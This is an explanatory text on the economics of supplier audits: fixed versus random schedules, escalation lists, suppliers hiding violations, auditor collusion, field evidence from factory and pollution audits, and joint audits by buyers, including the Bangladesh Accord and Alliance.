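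Auditing at regular intervals makes sense because a clean report becomes less informative over time. In the earlier example, where inspectors find 60% of violations, a clean report lowers the chance of a violation from 20% to about 9%. If 6% of compliant factories start to violate each year, that chance rises to about 15% after one year and 20% after two. With an audit cost of 5 and a harm of 50 from each undetected violation, an audit pays for itself once the chance of a violation reaches 5/(0.6 × 50), or about 17%. The buyer should therefore audit every two years, since after one year the chance is still below 17%.

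Regular visits are a poor incentive when a factory can hide a violation quickly, for example by unlocking its exits for the visit. Random visits make a locked exit equally risky every day. In a 2018 version of their paper, Varas and colleagues describe a policy that a buyer could run with random inspections and two lists, one of recently inspected suppliers and one of the rest.

Some violations leave lasting evidence, such as false entries in a wage ledger. An audit scheduled for two years from now can then still lead to punishment for a violation today, so random dates are not automatically better. The choice between fixed and random dates depends partly on whether the violation might end the contract before the inspector arrives.

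Suppose a factory earns 50 a year from the buyer if it violates the safety terms and 20 if it complies, and discounts future profits at 20% a year. An audit reveals any violation since the last audit. Violations also come to light without an audit, through an accident or a news report, at a rate of 20% a year. In either case, the buyer ends the contract. Complying forever is worth 20/0.2 = 100, while violating forever with no audits is worth 50/(0.2 + 0.2) = 125.

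With fixed dates, the buyer must visit about every four years to make complying at least as profitable as violating. With random dates, one visit every ten years on average is enough, because violating is then worth 50/(0.4 + 0.1) = 100. If each audit costs 5, the random schedule costs 2.5 in present value and the fixed one about 4. Fixed visits must be more frequent because a factory that may be exposed long before a visit four years away gives that visit little weight, whereas a random visit could come this week. Without the risk of exposure, both schedules would cost 7.5.

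Random audits suit safety terms meant to prevent accidents. Regular reviews are cheaper for work whose success ends the contract, such as developing a new part, because a supplier that neglects the work prolongs the contract and so expects to still be under it at the next review.

When inspectors are unreliable, a second visit soon after a pass will probably miss what the first one missed, so the buyer should space its audits out. If the risk of an accident is high enough to justify random dates, the best schedule leaves a period without audits after each visit and then sets the next date at random.

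All of this assumes that the buyer keeps its promises, which a supplier can check more easily if the buyer promises announced visits than if it promises a random rate. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies an inspector who wants a firm to comply and to admit when it doesn't. They find that predictable inspections achieve maximum compliance. The inspector visits in regular cycles and suspends them while the firm is reporting its own violation, when a visit would reveal little new.

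### After a pass or a failure

Many buyers would audit a factory more after a bad result and less after a good one. This escalation rule can make a small budget go further, though it works somewhat differently than one might expect.

Suppose 100 factories would each spend 30 to comply. The buyer doesn't want to drop any of them, but it withholds 60 from a factory that fails an audit. It must therefore audit a factory with a probability of 50% to deter it from violating. The buyer can afford eight audits a year. If it spreads them evenly, a violation costs a factory 8% × 60 = 4.8 on average, which is less than the 30 it saves, so all 100 factories violate.

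Now let the buyer keep two lists. It audits factories on the ordinary list at a rate of 5% and factories on the watch list at 20%. A factory that fails an ordinary audit moves to the watch list and stays there until it passes an audit. If a factory cares about its average yearly cost, it compares these options:

| What the factory does | Average cost per year |
|---|---|
| Always complies | 30 |
| Always violates, and so stays on the watch list | 12 |
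| Violates on the ordinary list, complies on the watch list | 8.4 |

The last option is the cheapest. The factory spends an average of 20 years on the ordinary list, pays 60 when the buyer catches it, and then complies for five years at 30 a year, for a total of 210 over 25 years.

If all the factories do this, about 80 are on the ordinary list and 20 on the watch list at any time. Each year, each list gets four audits and four factories move each way between the lists. The same eight audits now keep 20 factories compliant instead of none. Auditing 16 chosen factories at 50% and ignoring the rest would keep 16 compliant. But with a budget of 20 audits, auditing a chosen group would keep 40 factories compliant, while the best two-list rule would keep about 36.

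Factories on the watch list comply because they want to return to the ordinary list, where the expected penalty for violating is lower. Extra audits alone can't make factories on the ordinary list comply, because a factory that always complies loses nothing from more visits.

For that, the watch list has to cost compliant factories money too. Suppose the buyer gives listed factories smaller orders, which reduces each one's profit by 45 a year, and audits half of them each year. A compliant factory then spends an average of two years on the list and loses 90. Failing an audit now costs 60 + 90 = 150, so an ordinary audit rate of 20% is enough to keep all 100 factories compliant. Without the list, the same 20 audits a year would keep only 40 compliant. The buyer needs accurate inspectors, though. If they wrongly fail 5% of compliant factories, about one compliant factory a year will lose 150.

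*Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) studies an employer who chooses both how to monitor a worker and when to dismiss them. The best monitoring for motivating lasting effort produces rare bad news that leads to immediate dismissal, and this news becomes rarer and more precise over time. For a buyer, this suggests auditing suppliers with long clean records less often but more thoroughly. Accidents can also trigger closer monitoring. *Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts* (2020) studies contracts that pay an agent to reduce the rate of harmful events. The best contract bases both payments and monitoring on when past events happened.

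### Testing schedules against firms that game them

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) compares audit schedules in a simulation set under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to report regularly on how they moderate content. A simulated firm reports a figure in each of 12 half-yearly rounds, and an auditor checks the figure in some of them. The paper tests five audit policies against five ways of misreporting. The table shows three of these.

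| Audit policy | Rounds before it catches a constant 5-point exaggeration | Catches a firm that exaggerates only between audits | Catches a firm that exaggerates and shrinks its sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | No | No |
| Every third round | 2.0 | No | No |
| Four random rounds, dates published | 1.3 | No | No |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample size | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| Every fourth round, then every round after a suspicious result | 4.0 | No | No |

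The escalation policy is slow to catch the constant exaggeration because it starts with fewer audits. But once it does, it audits every later round, so it leaves half as much misreporting unaudited as the policies that audit every third round do.

No policy catches a firm that knows the audit dates and reports honestly only on those dates. Escalation doesn't help, because the auditor never sees the suspicious result that would trigger it. Random dates don't help either if the auditor publishes them in advance. When Burnat and Davidson kept the random dates secret, the auditor caught the firm in all 30 simulated runs. Detection took 1.3 rounds on average if the firm always exaggerated and 2.1 if it tried to guess the dates. A buyer that commits to an audit rate can publish the rate, but it should keep each supplier's date secret until the visit.

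The firm that shrinks its sample goes undetected because small samples vary more by chance. When a figure is based on 1,000 cases, the auditor flags a gap of more than about 3 points, but with 100 cases, chance alone could explain a gap of almost 10, so a 5-point exaggeration passes. Under the escalation policy, the auditor responds to the gap by auditing more often, but each audit has the same weakness. A minimum sample size solves this, though it also flags firms that really do have few cases.

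The simulation tests the schedules and doesn't predict what firms will do. Its firms have no costs or profits and never change their plan after being caught, and Burnat and Davidson chose the size of the exaggeration so that it could go unnoticed in a small sample. Factory inspectors would still recognize the problem they identify, because an auditor who sees the time cards of only ten workers out of a thousand can visit every month and miss violations.

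## When do audits lead suppliers to hide violations instead of fixing them?

Most of the calculations so far assume that inspectors have a fixed chance of finding a violation, such as 60%. But a supplier can lower that chance by falsifying records or coaching its workers. A factory that expects an audit can spend money on fixing a violation, such as by building a staircase, or on hiding it, and more audits make both more worthwhile.

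Plambeck and Taylor analyse this choice. In their model, a buyer decides how much to audit while a supplier decides how much to spend on complying and how much on hiding. If an audit finds a violation, the buyer doesn't order and the supplier loses its margin. If the audit misses one, the buyer orders and bears the cost of any harm. Three quantities matter:

- a is the chance of an audit.
- h is the supplier's hiding effort, the chance that it manages to hide a violation.
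- M is the margin it would lose by failing.

If inspectors find every violation the factory hasn't hidden, audit intensity is a × (1 − h). The margin that a little more compliance effort protects is then proportional to a × (1 − h) × M, so for a given margin, compliance effort rises and falls with audit intensity.

### The backfiring condition

When the buyer audits more, a goes up, but hiding becomes more worthwhile, so 1 − h goes down. The extra audits backfire if 1 − h shrinks by a larger percentage than a grows. Plambeck and Taylor's backfiring condition states when that happens. If C(h) is the cost of hiding, the condition is

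C′(h) > (1 − h) × C″(h)

Here C′ is the cost of hiding a little more, and C″ is how fast that cost rises as hiding increases. If the buyer audits 1% more often, the return on hiding rises by 1%, so the factory hides more until C′ has also risen by 1%. The more slowly C′ rises, the more hiding the factory has to add. The same increase in hiding also matters more when the factory already hides well. Going from 10% to 20% hidden removes a ninth of what an auditor could find, while going from 80% to 90% removes half.

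If the cost of hiding grows with the square of h, the condition holds whenever the factory hides more than half of its violations. If it grows with the cube, the threshold is two-thirds. Whatever the cost curve, it is enough that the factory is likely to hide its violations successfully.

Suppose a factory earns a margin of 100 on its order. Guaranteeing compliance would cost it 60, and guaranteeing that a violation stays hidden would cost it 50. Both costs grow with the square of the effort. For simplicity, an accident costs the factory itself nothing.

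| Chance of an audit | Chance of hiding a violation | Audit intensity | Chance the factory complies | Audits that find a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 17% | 14% | 71% |
| 40% | 31% | 28% | 23% | 53% |
| 60% | 43% | 34% | 29% | 41% |
| 70% | 49% | 35% | 30% | 36% |
| 80% | 57% | 34% | 29% | 31% |
| 90% | 69% | 28% | 23% | 24% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Up to an audit rate of about 70%, auditing more makes the factory safer. Beyond that, the factory becomes more dangerous, but its audit results keep improving. A buyer that judges its programme by the share of factories that pass would see steady progress from the top of the table to the bottom.

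Under the backfiring condition, a buyer that can commit to an audit rate in advance should choose a lower rate than it would without commitment. This differs from the inspection game, where commitment kept the buyer auditing.

### Publicity, loans and margins

The factory's choices in this example depend only on a × M, the chance of an audit times the loss from failing it, so raising that loss has the same effect as auditing more often. Suppose the buyer audits 80% of the time and starts to publish failed audits. Other customers then leave too, and the factory loses 112.5 instead of 100 when it fails. Its chance of complying falls from 29% to 23%.

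A lower margin can make a supplier more likely to comply, but only where hiding already works well. At an audit rate of 90%, cutting the price from 6.5 to 6 on the 40-unit order reduces the margin from 100 to 80 and raises the chance of complying from 23% to 30%. At an audit rate of 40%, the same price cut lowers the chance of complying from 23% to 20%. Higher wages for workers reduce the margin in the same way. The result at 90% contradicts the deterrence condition, a × L ≥ k, under which a supplier with more to lose always behaves better.

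Loans backfire under the same condition if the supplier is short of money. Suppose the buyer always audits, and the factory has only 18 to spend on compliance and hiding combined. It does best by spending about 5 on compliance and 13 on hiding, which gives it a 30% chance of complying. If the buyer lends it 10, the factory spends the whole loan on hiding and also shifts 2 from compliance to hiding, so its chance of complying falls to 22%.

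Penalties can reduce compliance even when the supplier hides almost nothing. In one of Plambeck and Taylor's numerical examples of this, the buyer starts fining the supplier about 15% of what an unsafe factory costs the buyer. Because the fine covers part of its losses, the buyer cuts its auditing from 62% to 38%, and the supplier's compliance effort drops from 36% to 28%.

In another example, the supplier hides 93% of its violations. If the buyer threatens to end the contract when it detects an attempt to deceive the auditor, hiding falls to 71%, but compliance effort also falls, from 10% to 9.5%. This supplier complies mainly because an accident would be expensive for it, and a supplier that may lose the contract for hiding is less likely to still be producing when an accident happens. In the model, a fine that rises with the amount of hiding works better because it reduces hiding and increases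 compliance effort.

### Signs that audits are backfiring

Plambeck and Taylor have only anecdotal evidence that the backfiring condition is common or becoming more common. A buyer could look for it by comparing audit reports with evidence the supplier doesn't control, such as accident records, confidential worker complaints or repeat measurements by another inspector. If audits regularly miss violations that these sources confirm and the supplier concealed, the condition probably holds.

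An audit can miss a violation because the inspector overlooks it or because the supplier hides it. An inspector who walks past a narrow staircase and one who accepts a forged fire certificate both write a clean report, but only the forgery suggests that more audits would lead to more hiding. Better training would help the inspector who missed the staircase.

A stronger test would raise the audit rate at randomly chosen factories and compare them with the rest. If auditors find fewer violations per visit at those factories but accidents and complaints don't fall, the suppliers are learning to pass audits without fixing the problems. As the table shows, falling violation counts alone aren't enough to tell whether suppliers are fixing violations or hiding them.

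Newswise's summary of Taylor's research mentions software that can produce two sets of reports. If such software lowers the marginal cost of hiding violations, the condition becomes easier to meet.

### Auditors who take bribes

A factory that can't hide a violation from an auditor may pay the auditor to leave it out of the report. *Responsible Sourcing Under Supplier-Auditor Collusion* models a buyer that uses audits to screen factories and knows some audits are corrupt. In the model, each factory effectively has a score for how responsibly it operates, and a higher score costs more to maintain.

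The best contract for the buyer is a "shutout" contract. The buyer sets a minimum score, pays one price to every factory that an auditor reports as meeting it, and buys nothing from the others. The buyer never gains by offering a lower price to factories with lower scores, because the harm those factories cause is assumed in the model to be large compared with the value of their goods.

Suppose a unit is worth 10 to the buyer, a perfect score of 100 costs a factory 6 a unit, and lower scores cost proportionally less. The buyer expects to lose 0.4 a unit for each point below 100. It pays 6 a unit, and if all auditors are honest, it sets the minimum score at 90, where its expected loss equals its margin of 4.

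Now suppose that in one case out of five the auditor and the factory are willing to collude, and that a colluding factory faces an expected penalty of 0.12 for every point it falls below the minimum. With a minimum of 90, factories that score as low as 80 would find it worthwhile to bribe the auditor. The buyer does better by raising the minimum to 92.5. Bribery is then worthwhile only for factories that score at least 85, though the buyer also turns away honest factories that score between 90 and 92.5.

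Raising the minimum score stops working if the expected penalty for bribery is below 0.06 per point. A factory then saves more by letting its score fall than it risks by bribing the auditor, so even the worst factories qualify when they can collude. In the example, the buyer would stop ordering if more than about 1.2% of audits were open to collusion. Under the shutout contract, the buyer therefore keeps the ordinary minimum, raises it, or orders nothing.

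The buyer could also send its own staff, who cost more but don't collude in the model. In-house audits are worthwhile only if they add less than about 0.2 to the cost of a unit when the penalty for bribery is 0.12 a point, or less than about 1.3 when the penalty is 0.07.

Outside auditors are also the better choice when collusion is almost certain, as long as the penalty is high enough for a raised minimum to work. If every auditor takes bribes, the buyer knows how much each report exaggerates, so it can set the minimum at 95 and get exactly the factories that actually score 90 or more. The paper argues that this is why many brands rely entirely on outside auditors and set higher requirements in high-risk countries. This explanation requires exaggeration to be predictable, because a buyer that can't tell whether a report is inflated by 5 points or 50 gains nothing from a higher minimum.

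### Evidence from nearly 17,000 audits

Auditors can also miss violations without being bribed. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One of the world's largest social auditing firms, which inspects working conditions for brands, carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009. The average audit found 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety.

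The statistical model compares audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories don't distort the results. It also controls for the number of times the firm had already audited the factory.

| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, not the buyer | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| At least one auditor has inspected the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
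| The best-trained auditor has taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | Almost 0.5 more |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, but this could be chance |

Teams with longer-serving auditors also reported more violations, though each extra year added less. A graduate degree made no clear difference.

The auditing firm told Short and colleagues that it chose teams mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that the toughest auditors went to the worst factories. The results show that the choice of auditor changes the report, but not how far any report was from the truth, because nobody knows how many violations these factories really had.

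Who pays for the audit matters less than one might expect from a conflict of interest. In this sample, the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. Factories that paid therefore had little chance to seek out a lenient auditor, and that chance probably matters more than the payment itself.

### An experiment with polluting factories

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

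*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

With the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need such an audit. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

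- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

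The researchers also had the same engineers check some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. About 29% of the readings that auditors reported there were falsely below the legal limit, and many clustered just under it. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from a better set of auditors.

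About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at the plants in both groups and found that average pollution was also lower under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, as one would expect, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

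This is the strongest evidence that better auditing can reduce harm as well as change reports, because the researchers assigned the plants at random and measured pollution separately from the audits. It also shows that the backfiring condition doesn't always hold. Plants in both groups knew the audit dates in advance and could have cut pollution only on those days, yet those under the new system still polluted less. Under the old system, the cheapest way to hide pollution was probably to buy a friendly report. The reform made that much harder, so in Plambeck and Taylor's terms it raised the cost of hiding.

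The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, since every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because higher pay without back-checks leaves room for side payments, and auditors who are back-checked but not randomly assigned still want a reputation for leniency. They also report non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in its own right.

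Two features may be hard for a private buyer to copy: the auditors were paid from funds raised for the study, and the regulator could order a plant's electricity cut off. The researchers matched 8,627 inspections to 4,269 warnings and penalties in the regulator's records for 2008 to 2011. Truthful reports would probably have done much less if they had gone to a buyer that never acted on them.

In 2015 the regulator reformed the whole audit system to require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials.

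### What brands' own records show

It is hard to tell from audit records whether factories improve, even when the records cover several years. In Short and colleagues' data, a factory's second, third and fourth audits found 0.9, 2.2 and 2.8 fewer violations than its first. The factories may have fixed what the auditors found, or they may have learned what auditors look for. Most likely both happened, and the counts don't show how much each contributed.

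In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause studied Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. They found that monitoring alone had produced only limited results. Conditions seemed to improve considerably where Nike also helped suppliers address the causes of the problems, for example by enabling them to schedule their work better.

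A factory that accepts more orders than it can sew in a normal week will break the limit on working hours, however often someone inspects it. Help with scheduling removes the reason for the violation. However, the Nike evidence doesn't come from an experiment, and Nike may have given more help to suppliers that were already willing to change. The scores also come from Nike's own audits, so they leave out any violations its inspectors missed.

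### Suppliers who decide how much an auditor can see

A factory can hide violations only from an auditor it has already let in, but a company that sells an AI system can decide beforehand how much of the system outsiders can examine. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models such a company, called the vendor, and a deployer that builds the system into its work.

The vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. The deployer buys the system only if it meets a minimum standard of auditability, such as a set of documents and standard tests, and then decides how closely to monitor it. A regulator can fine the vendor only if someone has evidence of harm.

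The vendor always does exactly the minimum, because doing more would cost money and create evidence against it without winning more business. How much it spends on reducing harm depends on how likely evidence is to come to light. If switching vendors would be expensive for the deployer, the deployer has less to gain from evidence and monitors less, so the vendor spends less on reducing harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, meaning that the vendor meets every visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

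In their numerical example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing:

| Situation | Vendor's reduction in the chance of harm | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is expensive, no independent audits | 23 points | 37% |
| Switching is cheap, no independent audits | 33 points | 27% |
| Switching is cheap, strong independent audits | 60 points | 0% |

Independent audits, if strong enough, eliminate proxy compliance no matter how expensive it is to switch vendors, because they don't rely on the deployer's monitoring or the vendor's cooperation. Mandatory incident reports and liability for actual harm also help, since neither depends on evidence the vendor controls. The model's numbers are only illustrative, and it covers one vendor at one point in time.

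A customer without outside auditors can still raise the minimum access its contract requires. The vendor will provide that much as long as the business is worth it, but it won't volunteer more. If the deployer doesn't monitor at all, the formula gives an 18-point reduction in harm when the minimum is 0.2 on the model's scale from 0 to 1, and a 39-point reduction when it is 0.5.

Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can become proxy compliance if vendor and auditor both benefit from the appearance of rigour. Gujarat's old audit system seems to have worked that way, because both the plants and their auditors gained from cheap reports with pollution readings just below the limit.

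### Making hiding cost more than complying

Take the factory from the first table at an audit rate of 90%, where it has a 23% chance of complying. The buyer could change one thing at a time:

| Change | Chance the factory complies |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Lower the audit rate to 70% | 30% |
| Cut the factory's margin from 100 to 80 | 30% |
| Raise the cost of certain hiding from 50 to 60 | 43% |
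| Lower the cost of certain compliance from 60 to 50 | 47% |

Auditing less and paying less both help, but making hiding more expensive or compliance cheaper helps much more. Either of these last two changes also brings hiding below 50%, the level above which audits backfire, so more audits make the factory safer again.

Unannounced visits should make violations harder to hide, because the factory has to stay ready all year. But the evidence for them is weaker than their reputation suggests. Short and colleagues found only 0.2 more violations on average in unannounced visits than in visits announced several weeks ahead. This average covers all types of violation, so it may understate the value of surprise for those a factory can hide quickly, such as locked exits.

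**Random assignment and back-checks** are meant to keep auditors honest. On a small scale, a buyer could pick the auditor for each visit at random from a list of approved firms, pay the auditor a fixed fee itself, and send a second team to recheck a fifth of the sites. If a back-check costs as much as an audit, this adds 20% to the audit bill. A supplier's false records can still fool both teams.

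**Worker reports** reach the buyer without going through the factory's managers or the auditor. A worker who walks past a chained exit every day knows about it even if the factory hides it during audits. Newswise lists hotlines for reporting hazards among Taylor's proposals, along with cooperation between buyers and campaign groups to make hiding violations more costly. It also notes that workers often fear for their jobs, so a hotline helps only if callers trust that their employer won't identify them.

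**Help with compliance** makes it cheaper for suppliers to comply. Taylor suggests training them to schedule production better and reduce their costs, which is close to what seemed to work at Nike. Such training differs from the loans that were found to backfire, because a factory can spend a loan on anything, including better forgeries, while a production engineer who spends a month on the sewing floor is of little use for hiding violations. A buyer that wants to fund a safety improvement, such as a staircase, should therefore pay the builder directly.

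Plambeck and Taylor point out that a supplier whose own building is compliant, perhaps because the buyer invested in it, may still pass part of the order to subcontractors the buyer never approved. Their results apply to this kind of evasion too. A buyer that has paid for the staircase should also estimate how many shirts the factory can sew in a month, and ask questions if it delivers many more.

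## Should buyers who share a supplier audit it together?

Most garment factories supply several brands. When one brand audits a factory and makes it unlock its exits, the other brands benefit without paying, so each brand has a reason to leave the auditing to the others. Economists call this free-riding.

Suppose two buyers of equal size share a factory, and a violation costs each of them 50. Each extra audit makes a violation less likely, but by a smaller amount than the one before.

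| Audits a year | Chance of a violation | Average harm to each buyer | Saving from the last audit, per buyer | Saving from the last audit, both buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20 | – | – |
| 1 | 20% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 10% | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 5% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

If an audit costs 12, neither buyer will pay for one alone, because it would save that buyer only 10. But it would save the two buyers 20 in total, so they should do one a year together. If they split the bill, each pays 6, and each buyer's average yearly cost falls from 20 to 16.

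If an audit costs 8, one buyer will audit the supplier once a year. The other won't add a second audit, because it would save that buyer only 5, even though it would save the pair 10. If they split the bill, each pays 4 per audit, so both want two audits a year, which is also the best number for the pair. Their combined cost falls from 28 to 26.

The free-rider is harder to persuade, because an even split would raise its total cost, including harm, from 10 to 13. The buyer that was already auditing would have to cover about 11.5 of the 16 in audit costs. Its total would then fall from 18 to 16.5, and the free-rider's from 10 to 9.5.

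Having many buyers also weakens each one's threat to leave. Suppose keeping the safety terms costs a factory 30, and it earns a margin of 20 from each of five buyers. No single buyer can deter a violation, even by auditing every year, because losing that buyer costs the factory only 20. Under a collective penalty, in which all five leave after one failed audit, the factory stands to lose 100, so an audit intensity of 30% is enough.

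### Joint audits and shared audits

Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty*, compare three schemes for two identical buyers and one supplier:

- With independent audits, each buyer inspects alone and drops the supplier only if its own audit finds a violation.
- In a joint audit, the buyers inspect together and split the cost, and both drop a supplier that fails.
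- With shared audits, each buyer inspects alone and passes its report to the other, and both drop a supplier that fails either audit.

The buyers choose their audit intensity and the supplier chooses its compliance effort without seeing each other's choice. In Caro and colleagues' examples, each buyer pays the supplier 900 for goods it resells at 1,800. A buyer that misses a violation still earns its 900 margin but loses 1,000 on average to bad publicity, so catching the violation saves it 100. A supplier that fails an audit loses the 900 payment and 1,000 in goodwill with each buyer. Full compliance costs the supplier 800.

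Write a for audit intensity and e for compliance effort, and suppose certain detection costs 200. Both costs grow with the square of the effort. A buyer that audits alone does best with

a = 100 × (1 − e) / (2 × 200)

and a buyer that pays half the bill for a joint audit wants twice as much:

a = 100 × (1 − e) / 200

In both schemes, the supplier's best response is

e = a × 1,900/800

Solving these equations together, and the corresponding ones for shared audits, gives the following results.

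| | Independent | Shared | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit intensity of one inspection | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Chance that a buyer learns of a violation | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| Chance that the supplier complies | 37% | 50% | 54% |
| Each buyer's profit | 277 | 407 | 448 |
| Supplier's profit | 1,315 | 1,201 | 1,167 |

The supplier follows the same rule under independent and joint audits because its average loss is the same. For example, two separate audits that each carry a 20% chance of losing one buyer are as bad, on average, as one audit with a 20% chance of losing both. One inspection with a collective penalty therefore deters as much as two separate ones. Compliance rises from 37% to 54% entirely because the buyers split the audit's cost. An owner who could survive losing one buyer but not both would probably fear the joint audit more than the model assumes.

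Buyers who share audits still free-ride to some extent. Each buyer's own inspection matters only if the other buyer's inspection misses the violation, so both inspect less. In the table, the extra reports more than make up for this, but they don't if compliance is expensive for the supplier and audits are very cheap. With a compliance cost of 1,500 and an audit cost of 10, sharing cuts each buyer's audit intensity from 68% to 43%, and the supplier's chance of complying falls from 86% to 85%.

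Caro and colleagues prove that, at a fixed price, the joint scheme always raises compliance and the buyers' profits compared with independent audits, and never raises the supplier's profit. In the table, each buyer gains 171 and the supplier loses 148, so if each buyer paid the supplier 80, everyone would be better off. Such a payment is always possible if a missed violation costs each buyer more than full compliance costs the supplier, or if audits are cheap enough. With a compliance cost of 1,500, no such payment is possible once detecting a violation with certainty costs more than about 191.

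When the buyers also set the price, Caro and colleagues have to rely on computed examples. In these examples, the joint scheme still produces the most compliance and the highest profits for buyers, and the supplier still earns least. Buyers pay a higher price under the joint and shared schemes than under independent audits if audits are expensive, but they don't need to if audits are cheap, because they can inspect more instead.

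### When the buyers are rivals

Caro and colleagues' buyers don't compete for customers. For buyers that do, a scandal at a rival's supplier can be good news.

Chen, Qi and Dawande (2017), in *Supplier Centrality and Auditing Priority in Socially-Responsible Supply Chains*, study two competing firms that can't audit every supplier. Each firm has its own supplier, and a third supplier serves both. Auditing the shared supplier is better for the firms' combined profit, but competition leads each firm to neglect it.

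Suppose, for example, that all three suppliers are equally likely to violate the safety terms. If a firm's own supplier has a scandal, the firm loses 50, including 20 that goes to its rival as customers switch. A scandal at the common supplier affects both firms, so customers can't avoid it by switching, and each firm loses only 40.

| Scandal prevented | Saving for the firm that audits | Saving for both firms |
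|---|---|---|
| At its own supplier | 50 | 30 |
| At the common supplier | 40 | 80 |

Each firm audits its own supplier, although the pair would save far more by auditing the one they share. Neither does so because half the benefit would go to a competitor. Zhang's single buyer also tended to leave a shared dye works unaudited, but because the dye works was too valuable to drop. Chen and colleagues find that the two firms stop neglecting the common supplier if they audit it jointly and divide the cost fairly.

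Rivals could instead audit suppliers separately and share the reports. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo both belong to AIM-PROGRESS, a group of consumer-goods companies that share supplier audits, while their competitor Dr Pepper does not, according to *Supplier Audit Information Sharing and Responsible Sourcing*. The paper models two competing manufacturers that can buy from either a cheap supplier that may be violating the terms or a safe, more expensive one. In the model, the manufacturers agree to share reports if the safe supplier's extra cost is fairly low or fairly high, but not if it is in between.

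In the middle range, the two manufacturers tend to buy from different suppliers, and the one with the safe supplier gains customers if the other has a scandal. Sharing audit reports makes their decisions more alike, so at least one of them would be worse off.

Sharing audit reports can also make sourcing less responsible. If the safe supplier costs only a little more, both manufacturers would buy from it when each sees only its own audit report, even a clean one. In the earlier example, one clean report lowers the chance of a violation from 20% to 9%, and a second independent one lowers it to 4%, which may be low enough for them to choose the cheap supplier. If the safe supplier costs a lot more, sharing makes sourcing more responsible, because at least one manufacturer would buy from the cheap supplier anyway, and two reports are more likely to expose a violator.

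The model treats the cheap supplier's risk as fixed, so it leaves out the deterrent effect of audits. Its warning applies mostly to audits that buyers use to choose suppliers.

*Cooperative approaches to managing suppliers* (Fang and Cho, 2020) does let firms' audits influence how suppliers behave, and its conclusion is also mixed. Firms want to cooperate when one firm's violation hurts the others, for instance because customers distrust the whole industry. But neither joint nor shared audits necessarily make suppliers more responsible, especially when a firm gains from its rivals' scandals. Fang and Cho recommend monitoring how hard each firm audits, especially when customers switch brands easily.

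A sharing scheme also has to stop members from passing on only the reports that suit them. AIM-PROGRESS members must commit to a list of suppliers before the audits, and the auditors submit their unredacted reports directly.

### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 workers. Many large brands had been inspecting their Bangladeshi suppliers through separate programmes. After the collapse they formed two groups.

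European brands and labour unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, the forerunner of today's International Accord. Several US retailers objected to the unions' role and to legally binding arbitration, so they formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* reports that the Alliance had 29 members, including Walmart, Target and Gap, and covered between 600 and 700 factories with 1.21 million workers.

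Both groups replaced separate building inspections with shared ones and enforced them with a collective penalty. A factory that failed to take part in the Alliance's inspections, repairs or worker training lost every member's business. Over five and a half years the Alliance suspended 179 factories, equal to more than a quarter of its usual supplier base.

The Accord's terms were tougher than the Alliance's. Its members had a legal duty to drop a factory that didn't remove its hazards, and the Alliance had no such duty. Workers could also take legal action if the Accord broke its commitments. In the model of Caro and colleagues, legal liability raises buyers' losses from a missed violation, so they audit more, suppliers comply more and buyers earn less. A weaker threat to leave lowers compliance. The Alliance's 179 suspensions suggest that its threat was fairly strong in practice, even without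 a legal duty.

It is hard to say how much safer the pooled inspections themselves made the factories, because few factories were left untouched for comparison. After the disaster, the Accord and the Alliance oversaw 60% to 70% of the sector, and the government, with help from the International Labour Organization, was responsible for the rest.

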